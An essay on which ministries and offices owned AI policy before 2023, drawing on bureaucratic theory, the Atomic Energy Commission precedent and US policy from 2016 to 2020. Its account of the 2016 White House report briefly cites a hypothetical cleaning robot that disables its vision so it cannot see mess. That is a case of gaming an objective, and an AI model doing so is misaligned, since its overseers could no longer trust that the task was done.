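# Which ministries owned AI policy before 2023, and which questions they could ask

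## What it means for a ministry to own AI policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, spending programmes and official guidance through which governments promote AI, use it themselves and restrict what others do with it. It became a subject of its own in the late 2010s. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and 32 countries had one by December 2020, according to Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*. Many governments gave responsibility for it to ministries that already dealt with business, digital affairs, science or industry, or to small units inside them. Around 2021, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States, China, Canada, Germany and Japan all had somebody in charge of AI, but none had a body whose main task was AI that might transform or endanger society as a whole.

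A public body's remit is the range of subjects and tasks that the law and its superiors authorise and expect it to deal with. A body owns a policy when it drafts that policy, holds the budget and staff for it, and answers for the result. A dozen bodies may have AI in their remits while one of them owns the national strategy. When a subject concerns several ministries, governments often name one of them the lead department.

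### Ministries, agencies, regulators and advisers

A politician heads each ministry, called a department in Britain and the United States, and decides its policy. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the British handbook on public spending, the minister also divides responsibilities among junior ministers and chooses what to leave to officials.

An executive agency sits one level below a ministry. The Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies*, the British guide to these categories, describes it as delivering a service for its parent ministry and leaving policy advice to others. Companies House, an example from the Institute for Government's *Public bodies*, registers British companies, while the business ministry decides what company law should be. In American federal law, however, an "executive agency" can be a whole department.

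Regulators write and enforce rules for other people, usually with powers to inspect or audit. The OECD, a policy forum of mostly rich countries, calls them the "referees" of markets in *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016). Governments keep regulators at some distance from ministers, partly to shield their rulings from politics and partly, as the Institute for Government explains, because specialist knowledge tends to get lost in a general department. But statute also limits what a regulator may examine. Britain's Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, but many AI systems use no personal data, as the UK government pointed out in its *National AI Strategy* (2021).

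Advisory bodies are the most independent of ministers but have the least power. Britain's AI Council, a group of experts from industry, universities and the public sector, met quarterly and could not compel anyone to act. It still had some influence. In January 2021 it called for a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September.

AI bodies do not fit neatly into categories. Karine Perset of the OECD grouped countries by whether they had assigned AI to an existing ministry, created a new body or set up an expert group, and the United States appears under all three headings. We therefore learn little from what a body is called, and it is more useful to ask what it controls.

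### What an owner holds

Whoever drafts a policy decides which options reach the minister. In 2021 the British government told its Office for AI, a joint unit of DCMS and BEIS (the digital and business ministries), to draft a White Paper on regulating AI. The government named three main options: remove existing burdens, keep the system in which each sector's regulator handles AI, or add some cross-sector rules to supplement those regulators. It left room for other ideas, but a new AI regulator was not among the three. This may show an owner narrowing the options or, equally, one that knew what its ministers would accept, and we cannot tell which from the document alone.

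An office can be responsible for AI policy in name while other bodies hold the money and staff. In the United States, for example, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set up the National AI Initiative Office on 12 January 2021, as the Federal Laboratory Consortium reported, and the White House announced that it would oversee and carry out the national AI strategy. The *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter of the United States Code (2020) gave the office a narrower role. Its director had four duties, none of which included power over companies: to support two committees, act as a point of contact, conduct public outreach, and promote access to the initiative's results across government. The research money stayed in the budgets of the science, defence and energy bodies, and some of the office's staff were to come on loan from other departments.

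What a ministry's staff know matters, as well as how many of them there are. UKAuthority's *Departments search for deputy director to coordinate work and design Grand Challenge* reports that when the two British ministries advertised for a first head of the Office for AI, they wanted experience of the technology sector but did not ask for expertise in AI. That was reasonable for someone who was to build a team and promote the adoption of AI, though it would have been odd if the job had required judging whether a new system was dangerous.

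Legal powers usually belong to the minister or to a regulator, not to the unit that drafts the policy. The Office for AI looks like what the Cabinet Office calls an "office or taskforce". A minister can create such a body without legislation, and it has no legal personality of its own and usually lasts less than three years.

A ministry that owns AI policy also has to answer for it. In Britain, according to the Institute for Government, the secretary of state, the senior minister of a department, answers to Parliament for the whole department. Its top official, the accounting officer, answers separately for the money. Under the *Osmotherly Rules* (2014), the British guidance for officials who appear before parliamentary committees, the Public Accounts Committee may press that official on value for money. Having to defend their spending every year probably leads officials to favour results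 they can count, such as doctoral places, over preventing disasters, which is harder to measure. Accountability was more diffuse in the United States, where Congress required an annual budget report on the AI initiative to go to fifteen of its committees, from Armed Services to Energy and Natural Resources.

### Five questions about AI

Governments can ask at least five kinds of question about AI, which call for different powers and people: how to grow the industry, how to keep the use of AI fair, how to govern the state's own use, how to control information, and how to prevent catastrophe.

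Promoting growth takes money above all. It also takes visas, university places, public purchasing, and access to government data and computers, which economic ministries already have or can borrow. Officials need to understand economics, research funding and the firms, but they do not need to compel developers to do anything. Nearly everything in the first two parts of Britain's 2021 AI strategy consists of measures like these, from a review of the country's computing capacity to new visa routes for AI researchers.

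To keep the use of AI fair, a government has to intervene in particular decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan or an employer's screening of job applicants. Its powers come from discrimination, consumer and data protection law, and they include the right to demand records and impose penalties. The work needs lawyers and statisticians who can test whether a model treats groups of people differently. In 2021 Britain spread this work across regulators for data protection, competition, equality, finance and medical products. The UK government admitted that issues could fall into the gaps between them. It also worried that AI regulation might be "framed narrowly around prominent, existing cross-cutting frameworks", such as data protection, when the range of harms was much broader.

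The state's own use of AI raises some of the same worries about bias, but here the government is the customer and employer, so it can give instructions. The concern is automated decision systems, which are software that makes decisions about individuals, or helps officials make them, on matters such as benefits or visas. A central ministry can set conditions on purchases, require departments to publish what they run, or forbid a use. It needs auditors, procurement staff and administrative lawyers. Britain's central purchasing body had already built a basic ethics assessment into its agreement for buying AI.

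Information control is the question of what people may see and spread when software recommends, filters or fabricates content. A government that takes it up needs the power to order platforms to remove content, to make them explain how their recommendation systems work, or to license them. Its staff must judge content, which involves media and free-speech lawyers in a democracy and also propaganda officials in a one-party state. Both kinds of government ask the question. Britain's strategy, for example, listed deepfakes and targeted misinformation from authoritarian regimes among its present concerns.

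Preventing catastrophe is a government's most demanding task in AI policy, and it involves three concepts that writers often confuse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a national or global disaster, including through loss of human control. AI might transform an economy without matching people at everything, and a system far short of AGI might help somebody take down a power grid. Official language blurred these distinctions. The British strategy called a technology "transformative" if it could affect many sectors of the economy, which is a much weaker standard than change on the scale of the industrial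 revolution.

To do anything about catastrophic risk, a government would need to know what the leading developers are building, test it before release, and stop or delay it if the tests go badly. It would need machine-learning engineers of the kind those developers employ, specialists in weapons and cyber attack, and people cleared to read intelligence. In 2021 the UK government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims differ from those its makers intended. It told the Office for AI to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks, and it planned to evaluate the government's technical expertise. It listed work on catastrophic risks among the actions to take after twelve months or more. The US Congress directed an advisory committee, whose members the Secretary of Commerce appoints, to report on thirteen topics,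 and it included progress toward AGI under the third, the state of the science.

### Who owned AI around 2021

The table shows the position at the start of the decade. AI Index recorded the responsible body and aims for each government as of December 2020, but not the body's legal powers. For China, Canada, Germany and Japan, those powers follow from the kind of body, since a cabinet can issue regulations but a research institute can only award grants.

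| Government | Lead body | Main mission | Powers over AI developers | Flagship document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Office for AI, in the business and digital ministries | Growth, adoption and "pro-innovation" rules | None of its own; existing regulators applied general law | National AI Strategy (2021) |
| European Union | European Commission, through its digital department | Investment, skills and common rules | Could propose laws; no AI-specific law yet in force | Coordinated Plan on AI (2018); proposed AI Act (2021) |
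| United States | White House science office, with its National AI Initiative Office | Leadership in research and coordination of agencies | None | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 |
| China | State Council, the national cabinet | World leadership in AI by 2030 | Could issue binding regulations; the plan itself set targets | Next Generation AI Development Plan (2017) |
| Canada | CIFAR, a research institute | Researchers and research hubs | None; grants only | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy (2017) |
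| Germany | Ministries of research, economy and labour | Research strength and industrial value | Funding and general law; no AI-specific powers | AI Made in Germany (2018) |
| Japan | Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council | Use of AI across industry and public services | None specific to AI; coordination of ministries | A second national AI strategy (2019) |

AI Index counted a document as an AI strategy only if its stated objective was to support the development of AI while maximising its benefits. This excluded censorship rules and equality regulators' guidance, so the list was bound to turn up bodies that promote AI. It is good evidence of who held the national strategy, but poor evidence that nobody in the same government was asking other questions. China's cabinet, for example, set industrial targets in a plan that also dealt with ethical norms and national security. The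 European Commission's digital department combines jobs that other governments split up. Its task, as listed on its *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page in 2026, is to "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies.

Canada placed its strategy outside the ministries, giving CIFAR 125 million Canadian dollars to train and attract researchers. In 2019 it added an advisory council, which formed two working groups, one on commercialisation and one on public awareness, according to the OECD's *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (2021). Germany split AI policy among three ministries, budgeted three billion euros up to 2025, and hoped to make "AI made in Germany" a recognised mark of quality. Japan's first strategy, of 2017, came from an expert council created on the prime minister's orders and laid out three phases for the spread of AI through services and industry.

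These assignments may have shaped what officials could ask, or they may only have reflected what leaders already wanted. For policy purposes, asking a question means giving somebody the staff, money and duty to find an answer. Writing a sentence about AGI, as British officials in a growth unit did, is not enough by itself. On one view, the remit of the ministry that owns AI policy decides which questions get staff and money. A business ministry hears from businesses and hires economists, and its minister answers for growth, so its officials see the dangers of AI as obstacles to adoption. On the other view, leaders choose the ministry that fits their priorities. A prime minister gives AI to the business ministry because he or she wants a focus on business, so the ministry's questions are the prime minister's own.

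British practice gives some support to both views. The government has long defended the prime minister's freedom to reorganise departments "without undue delay" (its reply in the Select Committee on Public Administration's *Third Special Report*). In July 2026 a new prime minister used that freedom to move AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, into the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). If a leader can replace the owner of AI policy so easily, the owner is probably not much of a constraint. But Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, which criticises the same reorganisation, estimates that such moves could cost hundreds of millions of pounds and take time and focus away from other work. A leader who leaves AI policy where it is may therefore be content with the questions its owner asks, or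 may not think a change is worth the trouble. Cases in which the owner and the leader want the same thing can't show which view is right. Better evidence comes from cases in which the owner changed but the leader's aims did not, or the reverse.

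## How organisations choose their questions: theories from before the AI debate

Long before any ministry had an AI policy, political scientists were arguing about whether leaders or departments decide what a government works on. They drew their theories mostly from American government, and from subjects including small-town schools, the Cuban missile crisis and nuclear power. They disagree about how much a president or prime minister can do, but most accept that somebody settles which matters deserve a formal decision before anyone makes one.

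### Matters that never come up for decision

One way to find out who has power is to record who wins disputes. Bachrach and Baratz (1963) objected in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that this method misses the disputes that never start. People can also exercise power by limiting decisions to "safe" issues, a practice that they had begun to describe a year earlier and that they called nondecision-making. A town council that debates a clean-air rule and votes it down has decided to do nothing. In a nondecision, the rule never reaches the council because the town's values, procedures and existing power relations discourage anyone from proposing it.

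One example comes from a study of Springdale, a small town where the school administrators had serious grievances. They kept quiet because they knew that the town held rural values, settled issues by unanimous vote, and filled most of its leading posts with people who had no professional training. Nobody had refused them anything, and a researcher who read only the minutes of meetings would have found no conflict.

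Nondecisions are hard to study because they are things that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the rules and values that hold it back. To meet this demanding standard of proof for a ministry that kept a question about AI off its agenda, we would need to find somebody who had the question and some reason why they did not press it, since a lack of records might just mean that nobody had thought of it.

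They also used what the political theorist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions". If a president sends Congress only bills it is likely to pass, and Congress passes them all, the record doesn't show how much power the president has over Congress. For the same reason, a long run of ministerial approvals is poor evidence that the officials who draft the options are in charge.

### Routines, bargains and turf

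In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) examined what happens inside a government once an issue reaches it. He used three models, each giving a separate answer, to explain why the United States responded to the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962 with a naval blockade. He expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

Graham Allison's Model I treats the government as a single rational person, so an analyst using it explains a choice by showing that it served the country's goals. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers considered six courses of action, from doing nothing to invading Cuba. Kennedy chose a blockade, which was firmer than a protest and less rash than an attack. It left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and any fight would take place in the Caribbean, where the Americans were stronger.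 Anyone who reads a national AI strategy as a statement of what "Britain" or "China" wants is using this model.

In Model II, a government is a collection of "semi-feudal, loosely allied organizations" that divide responsibility for each large problem. Staff follow standard operating procedures, which are fixed rules for recurring tasks, and combine them into programmes, such as fighting an enemy unit or answering an embassy's cable. At short notice, leaders can choose only among existing programmes.

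Most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and its version also targeted airports, storage depots and artillery. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to call for heavy bombing. In the second week a closer look showed that the Soviets would need six days to move them, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade.

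Several parts of Model II concern what an organisation notices. Its staff see selected information, come from similar backgrounds, stay for years and earn promotion by the organisation's own standards. Outside clients reinforce their habits. When they meet an unfamiliar problem, they look for a remedy close to the symptom, and then close to what they already do. Allison argued that they also prepare for a few standard scenarios instead of estimating the probabilities of future events. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, although they were more likely to be needed to support troops on the ground, as in Vietnam. An official whose standard scenario is a slow-growing technology sector could neglect a disaster in the same way, without judging it improbable.

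Budgets reinforce this, because officials begin with last year's figures and adjust them slightly. Allison thought large changes were most likely when money was plentiful, after a long shortage of it, or after a dramatic failure.

Model III is about bargaining among individuals. Each holds a position that brings duties, information and allies, and so "where you stand depends on where you sit", a saying that Allison credited to the political scientist Don K. Price. In a dispute over a new bomber, for example, an admiral predictably called it a bad gamble and the Air Force secretary praised it. Bargaining follows what Allison called action-channels, the regular routes by which a government deals with a type of issue. The route determines who takes part, when and with what advantages. Junior officials frame most problems and specify most options, but they must compete for the attention of superiors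 who face hundreds of issues a day. On this account, Kennedy chose the blockade partly because the advisers he trusted most had united behind it, and partly because nobody had checked the Air Force's estimate.

The missile crisis also included a dispute over which agency owned a task. On 4 October 1962 the committee in charge of spy flights decided to send a U-2 aircraft over western Cuba. The Defense Department wanted an Air Force officer to fly it, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) insisted that intelligence flights were its job. The flight that found the missiles came ten days later. Allison called the delay nearly inevitable, since many jobs fall between jurisdictions and "vigorous organizations are imperialistic". Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, attributed only five of the ten days to the dispute, and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather.

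James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), doubted that agencies are so imperialistic. He thought their heads value autonomy, meaning few rivals and few outside constraints, more than size. In his terms, an agency has a sense of mission when its staff share and approve of a view of its central task. Such an agency does that task well but gives less energy to everything else. Its head will fight for turf that belongs to the mission but will try to avoid tasks that differ from it, need the cooperation of rivals, or would divide the agency's supporters. J. Edgar Hoover, for instance, long kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) out of narcotics work, which might have corrupted his agents.

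The two views predict different responses to catastrophic AI risk. If agencies take whatever they can get, several should have claimed this unowned risk as soon as anyone pointed it out. If Wilson is right, they would have left it alone, because it was hard to measure and remote from their missions, and working on it was likely to annoy the technology companies. Both men are probably right at different times. Few agencies claim a subject that has no budget, and more do once a leader announces one.

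### How a neglected issue gets attention

These theories explain stability rather well, but they are less helpful in explaining why a government suddenly takes up a subject it has ignored for years. John Kingdon studied such shifts in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport. He described three streams that run more or less independently.

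In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with, because an indicator gets worse, a disaster happens, or reports come back that an existing programme is failing. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals for years, and those that look workable, acceptable and affordable survive. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A subject has its best chance of being taken up when the three streams come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so it matters whether somebody, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, has a proposal ready and can attach it to a current problem.

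Kingdon's account leaves room for luck. He found that elected leaders and their senior appointees did most to decide which subjects received attention, while career officials had more influence over the alternatives. A president may therefore put AI on the agenda and still receive options that reflect what the lead department knows how to do.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), connected attention with ownership more directly. Their central idea is the policy monopoly, a stable group of institutions that controls both an issue and the accepted way of understanding it. While most people see pesticides as a way to improve harvests, farm officials and farm committees seem the natural choice to deal with them. If the public starts to see them as poison, health and environmental bodies have a claim to the issue too. People who are losing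 inside the monopoly therefore have a reason to take the issue to another venue, such as a court, a different committee or a state government, where a different understanding prevails. The new venue publicises that understanding, which draws in more venues, and a policy that has barely changed for decades can be transformed within a few years.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

One of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases was American nuclear power, which is also the best-known precedent for having one body both promote a dangerous technology and keep it safe. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. In 1954 it allowed private companies to own reactors and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to regulate it. A single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw the commission, and most of its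 members wanted more reactors. Together with the manufacturers and the electricity companies, they formed a policy monopoly based on a shared view of nuclear power as progress.

The commission did employ people who worried about accidents. In the early 1970s it held long public hearings on emergency cooling, the systems that are supposed to stop a reactor core from melting if a pipe breaks. The hearings revealed that engineers at the commission and its laboratories had doubts that its official position left out. Meanwhile, opponents of nuclear power had gone to other venues. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the commission was not taking its environmental duties seriously enough, and states and other congressional committees also became involved.

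Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Safety regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and research and promotion went to an energy research agency. The split was meant to remove a conflict of interest. Critics believed that officials responsible for the industry's success would not look hard for reasons to slow it down. Congress also wanted to bring energy research together after the 1973 oil embargo, so the reorganisation was not purely a test of separating promotion from safety.

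The split worked in part. The new regulators no longer had to answer for the growth of nuclear power, but they were largely the old regulators, with the old rules and licensing procedures. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, under the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that some of the old promotional outlook had survived the split. It also found that the regulators had concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, which caused this accident. The regulators put much more effort into operator training and control-room design only after the accident.

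So the reorganisation changed what officials were accountable for, but the accident did more to change what they examined. That fits Allison's view that organisations change most after a dramatic failure, though we cannot know how an undivided commission would have reacted to the same accident. Congress later had the opposite complaint, and in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 it told the regulators to rewrite their mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

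### When nobody agrees what kind of problem it is

Nuclear power had an obvious owner from the beginning, but AI does not, because a hospital, a bank and an air force can all use it. Jonathan Lewallen (2021), who studied cybersecurity, used the term "problem definition uncertainty" for the early period in which a new technology disrupts the existing categories and nobody has settled on new ones. Problem definition means choosing what kind of problem an issue is. *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) explains his argument that this choice helps determine who has the authority to make laws and rules about the issue. While the definition is unsettled, ownership is too, and each department can push its own version.

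Lemke and colleagues tested the idea in Germany, where the ministries for labour, the economy and research had led work on the national AI strategy. They collected 6,421 statements about AI from 2017 to 2019 and recorded which policy issue each speaker connected with it. The health and transport ministries each spoke about AI only in connection with their own field. The justice ministry, which also handled consumer protection, dealt mostly with civil rights. The labour and economy ministries covered a wider range of issues, but the research ministry spoke mainly about the economy as a whole.

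The evidence on ministries comes from newspaper articles, and journalists presumably ask the health ministry about health. It also covers only what ministries said in public, which may differ from what they assigned people to do. The governing parties had partly chosen this arrangement when they decided to handle digital subjects through each ministry's existing responsibilities, while two opposition parties wanted a digital ministry. A bureaucratic theory therefore explains only part of the fragmentation.

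### A paper on loss of control reaches a business ministry

Suppose an official in a business ministry in 2019 has the job of getting more companies to use AI. A research institute sends her a paper arguing that developers could lose control of a highly capable AI system. The paper recommends that the government hire people who can test the largest models before release.

She may never read the paper, because she has a consultation to finish and a trade association to meet, and the ministry has a standard reply for unsolicited research. Allison's Model II suggests that the paper will probably go no further, because the ministry does not prepare for loss of control. Kingdon would point out that no indicator has worsened and nothing has gone wrong, so few people regard the condition it describes as the government's problem. Even if she reads the paper and finds it convincing, she may say nothing,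 for the same reasons that the Springdale school administrators kept quiet. Her colleagues value growth, and she does not want to be known as the person who worries about science fiction.

If she does raise it, her manager will ask whether it falls within the ministry's remit. Wilson would expect resistance, because the subject is far from the ministry's mission and pursuing it would mean confronting the companies whose investment the ministry is trying to attract. The manager could pass the paper to the defence ministry, which might call it a civilian matter, or to the science ministry, which might call it a matter for regulators. On Lewallen's argument, none of the three ministries would be plainly wrong. Or the manager could keep the paper and change the question from "Could developers lose control of advanced AI?" to "Would companies adopt AI faster if they trusted it more?" The ministry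 already has money for technical standards and guidance that would help with the new question.

Suppose she keeps the original question and bids for six engineers to work on it. The ministry bases its budget on last year's, which has no such team. Her bid competes with one for doctoral places, whose sponsors can say how many students they will train. It must also go through the investment and trade teams, and under Model III each of them may ask for changes. The result could well be one temporary post and a promise to keep the subject under review, which nobody in particular had wanted.

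Finally, the minister, who is responsible for growth, reads a two-page summary with one line on loss of control. Baumgartner and Jones would expect little from a minister inside the policy monopoly, and would look for change when the researchers took their case to a parliamentary committee, the security services or the press. Krasner would start at the top. If the minister, or better the prime minister, had read about the danger and wanted to know more, the official who had filed the paper would have been told to write a briefing and would have started by the evening.

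### Do leaders choose the bureaucracy's questions?

Krasner thought the bureaucratic account of policy was misleading, and also dangerous because it excused elected leaders. If bureaucracies decide policy, voters have no reason to punish anybody for it. He mainly argued that Allison had treated departments as independent of the president, when the president shapes them. A president appoints their heads and can dismiss them, decides whose advice to hear, influences their budgets, moves tasks between them and creates new ones.

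He also denied that officials' views depend on the department they work for. During the missile crisis, the secretary of defense argued against the use of force while the generals urged it. Two of the most important advisers, Robert Kennedy and the president's counsel Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the president rather than to a department. Outsiders such as Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had no department to defend. He added that routines cannot explain abrupt reversals such as President Nixon's visit to China in 1972. He thought the most important choice of the missile crisis, to reject both inaction and diplomacy, came from President Kennedy's own values, and that another president might have chosen differently.

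Allison's article contains part of a reply. He argued that leaders can disturb what organisations do but cannot closely control it. He quoted Franklin Roosevelt, who compared changing the Navy to punching a feather bed until you are exhausted and finding it just as it was before. Krasner conceded some of this, finding Allison more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they reach them. More importantly, he accepted that departments may settle policy themselves where the president is not paying attention, though he blamed that on the president's failure to take control.

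That concession probably covers a good deal of AI policy before 2023. A prime minister who gives AI to a business ministry has chosen growth, but may never have considered loss of control. Krasner would answer that leaders attend to what they value, so neglect is itself a choice. I don't think this settles the matter, because leaders also learn from officials which issues exist. If officials pass on nothing about catastrophic risk, a leader's lack of interest is partly a result of the ministry's habits and can't fully explain them.

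In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) sorted models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether several share the same goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. Under this scheme, Allison's Models II and III could both fall into the same category, in which many imperfectly rational people pursue conflicting goals. Bendor and Hammond found it hard to tell what Allison's assumptions were and thought that many of his hypotheses followed only loosely from them. They also argued that several key propositions in Model II were logically wrong, and judged Model I much too simple because it leaves out how little governments know about one another.

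A perfectly rational government with poor information might ignore catastrophic AI risk even if organisational routines and turf battles played no part. Officials who agree completely about goals can still fail to coordinate, as Bendor and Hammond pointed out, so a warning might not reach the right person. A ministry's neglect of a risk is therefore consistent with nearly every model.

In Allison's defence, he had presented his propositions as tendencies and his three accounts of the blockade mainly as a way of generating hypotheses. Bendor and Hammond thought his first instincts were sound and wanted to keep the comparison of models. But their criticism means that anyone who borrows a claim from him should say what would count as evidence against it.

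### Four predictions

If ownership shapes the questions that officials work on, government records should bear out four predictions.

1. Owners will restate AI risk as something that their existing powers can treat. This follows from Allison's point that staff look for remedies close to what they already do. A business ministry should turn danger into a lack of trust that slows adoption, and a standards body should turn it into a problem of measurement. An owner that asked, unprompted, for new powers against loss of control would count against the prediction.

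2. A question outside every remit will get little work, even when individuals take it seriously. Work here means staff, money and deadlines, not a sentence in a strategy. Wilson's account of mission and the slow movement of budgets both point this way. We should find officials or advisers who raised the question and got nowhere. A well-funded team that formed without a new remit or an order from above would be hard to explain.

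3. Agencies that share AI will each ask their own question. The German ministries suggest as much, at least in what they said to newspapers. If agencies with different missions converged on one question without any central direction, the prediction would fail.

4. A new owner will bring new questions. Baumgartner and Jones lead us to expect this when an issue changes venue, but the Atomic Energy Commission suggests a delay where the new body inherits its predecessor's staff and procedures. If officials took up the new questions before the owner changed, ownership cannot have been the cause.

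Krasner could accept the first three and explain them by saying that leaders were content with the result. He would say of the fourth that a leader who wanted different questions changed the owner to get them. The order of events can help separate the two explanations.

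## The United States, 2016 to 2022: a science office and a standards institute

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, was the first owner of AI policy in the United States. It had no power over companies and worked mainly through advice to the president, research budgets and meetings between agencies. In May 2016 the office announced public workshops on AI and a new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Ed Felten, a computer scientist and then the government's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that AI raised questions about jobs, the economy, safety and regulation, FedScoop reported.

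According to Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group*, the office planned four workshops, on law and governance, social good, safety and control, and near-term economic effects. It later added a fifth, at a summit for entrepreneurs in California. Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the safety workshop. In *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, Ariel Conn (2016), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, called the federal system "woefully unprepared" for the technology.

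### General AI in the 2016 report

The National Science and Technology Council, which the White House uses to coordinate science across the government, published the subcommittee's findings on 12 October 2016 as *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a scientist at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report was more than the opinion of one science office, because the subcommittee included seven White House offices and twenty departments and agencies, among them the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency.

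The subcommittee distinguished narrow AI, which handles specific tasks such as translation, from general AI, or AGI, and thought a "broad chasm" seemed to separate them. The council's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the report, agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The report also described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and the fear that humans might lose control of their future or die out. The committee judged that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

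The committee argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not fears of harmful superintelligence were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused and to invest in research on longer-term ones. It agreed that harmful superintelligence deserved some attention as a precaution, but said this concern should not be "the main driver of public policy for AI".

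In their covering letter to the 2016 report, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called human-level general AI very unlikely within 20 years, or before about 2036. But the report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of general AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more. Both estimates could be right only if most of that probability fell between 2036 and 2040. The subcommittee called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and recommended repeating such surveys to see how opinion changed.

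The claim that the same policies suit both cases matters more, and is only partly true. Research on making systems reliable is worth paying for whether or not superintelligence is coming. But a government that took loss of control seriously would also want to know early what the leading laboratories were building, and passing a law and hiring the people to find out can take years. The subcommittee recognised part of this problem. It warned that competition might make laboratories more secretive, and asked workshop participants which milestones would suggest that general AI was close. One answer was transfer learning, in which a model trained to translate English into Spanish could use that knowledge to learn Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much faster.

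The subcommittee recommended that it monitor such milestones itself and report to senior officials. It also recommended that industry "keep government updated" on its progress, including whether it was likely to reach milestones soon. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring this request. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that could translate, write verse and answer questions without separate training for each task. OpenAI had no general duty to tell the government about the model beforehand.

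The subcommittee did take safety seriously in a narrower sense. It quoted at length from a paper by Amodei and others about a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to save time, or disable its vision so it couldn't see any mess. It recommended that AI and safety professionals build a mature field of AI safety engineering, as in aviation. It also wanted federal agencies to check that systems used for important decisions about individuals were effective and fair. These safety and fairness questions concerned systems that somebody was about to use, and agencies had experience with both kinds.

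Most of the 23 recommendations relied on things the subcommittee's members could already do, such as funding research, releasing data, training staff and adapting rules for cars and drones. The only new bodies it suggested were ones to support research. This is what we would expect if the offices that owned AI policy shaped the recommendations, although most people who responded to the White House's request for public comments also thought that broad regulation of AI would be unwise. The subcommittee left the effects of automation on jobs to a later report from the Executive Office of the President, produced by a team drawn largely from the president's economic and domestic policy offices. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, had already said that his biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it.

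### The 2019 order: leadership as the aim

Donald Trump became president in January 2017 and left AI policy with the science office. His executive order of 11 February 2019, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, launched a strategy called the American AI Initiative. He put the same science council's Select Committee on AI in charge of coordinating it.

Trump told agencies that fund research to make AI a budget priority. Agencies with useful data or computers had to give researchers better access to them, and agencies that award education grants had to favour AI in existing fellowships. He gave NIST 180 days to plan how the government should take part in setting technical standards. He also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and reviews new regulations, to write guidance for agencies that might regulate AI.

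The order defined "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research, prototypes and data sets. That definition suited an order about spending, but it left out any model that a private company had built with its own money. The president's national security adviser had to plan how to protect the American advantage in AI, where the danger was that a rival country would catch up. Congress had created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to study the military and security side.

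NIST delivered its plan on 9 August 2019, a day before the deadline. OMB had the same deadline for its guidance but did not issue it until November 2020.

### The 2020 guidance to regulators

OMB reviews regulations largely by comparing their costs and benefits, and its director, Russell Vought, approached AI in the same way. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) gave agencies ten principles, including public trust, fairness, safety and flexibility. Agencies had to consider how a rule would affect innovation, and compare the risks of an AI system with those of whatever it would replace. For instance, if AI made driving safer overall, regulators should presumably allow it even though it would sometimes cause crashes. Vought told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard.

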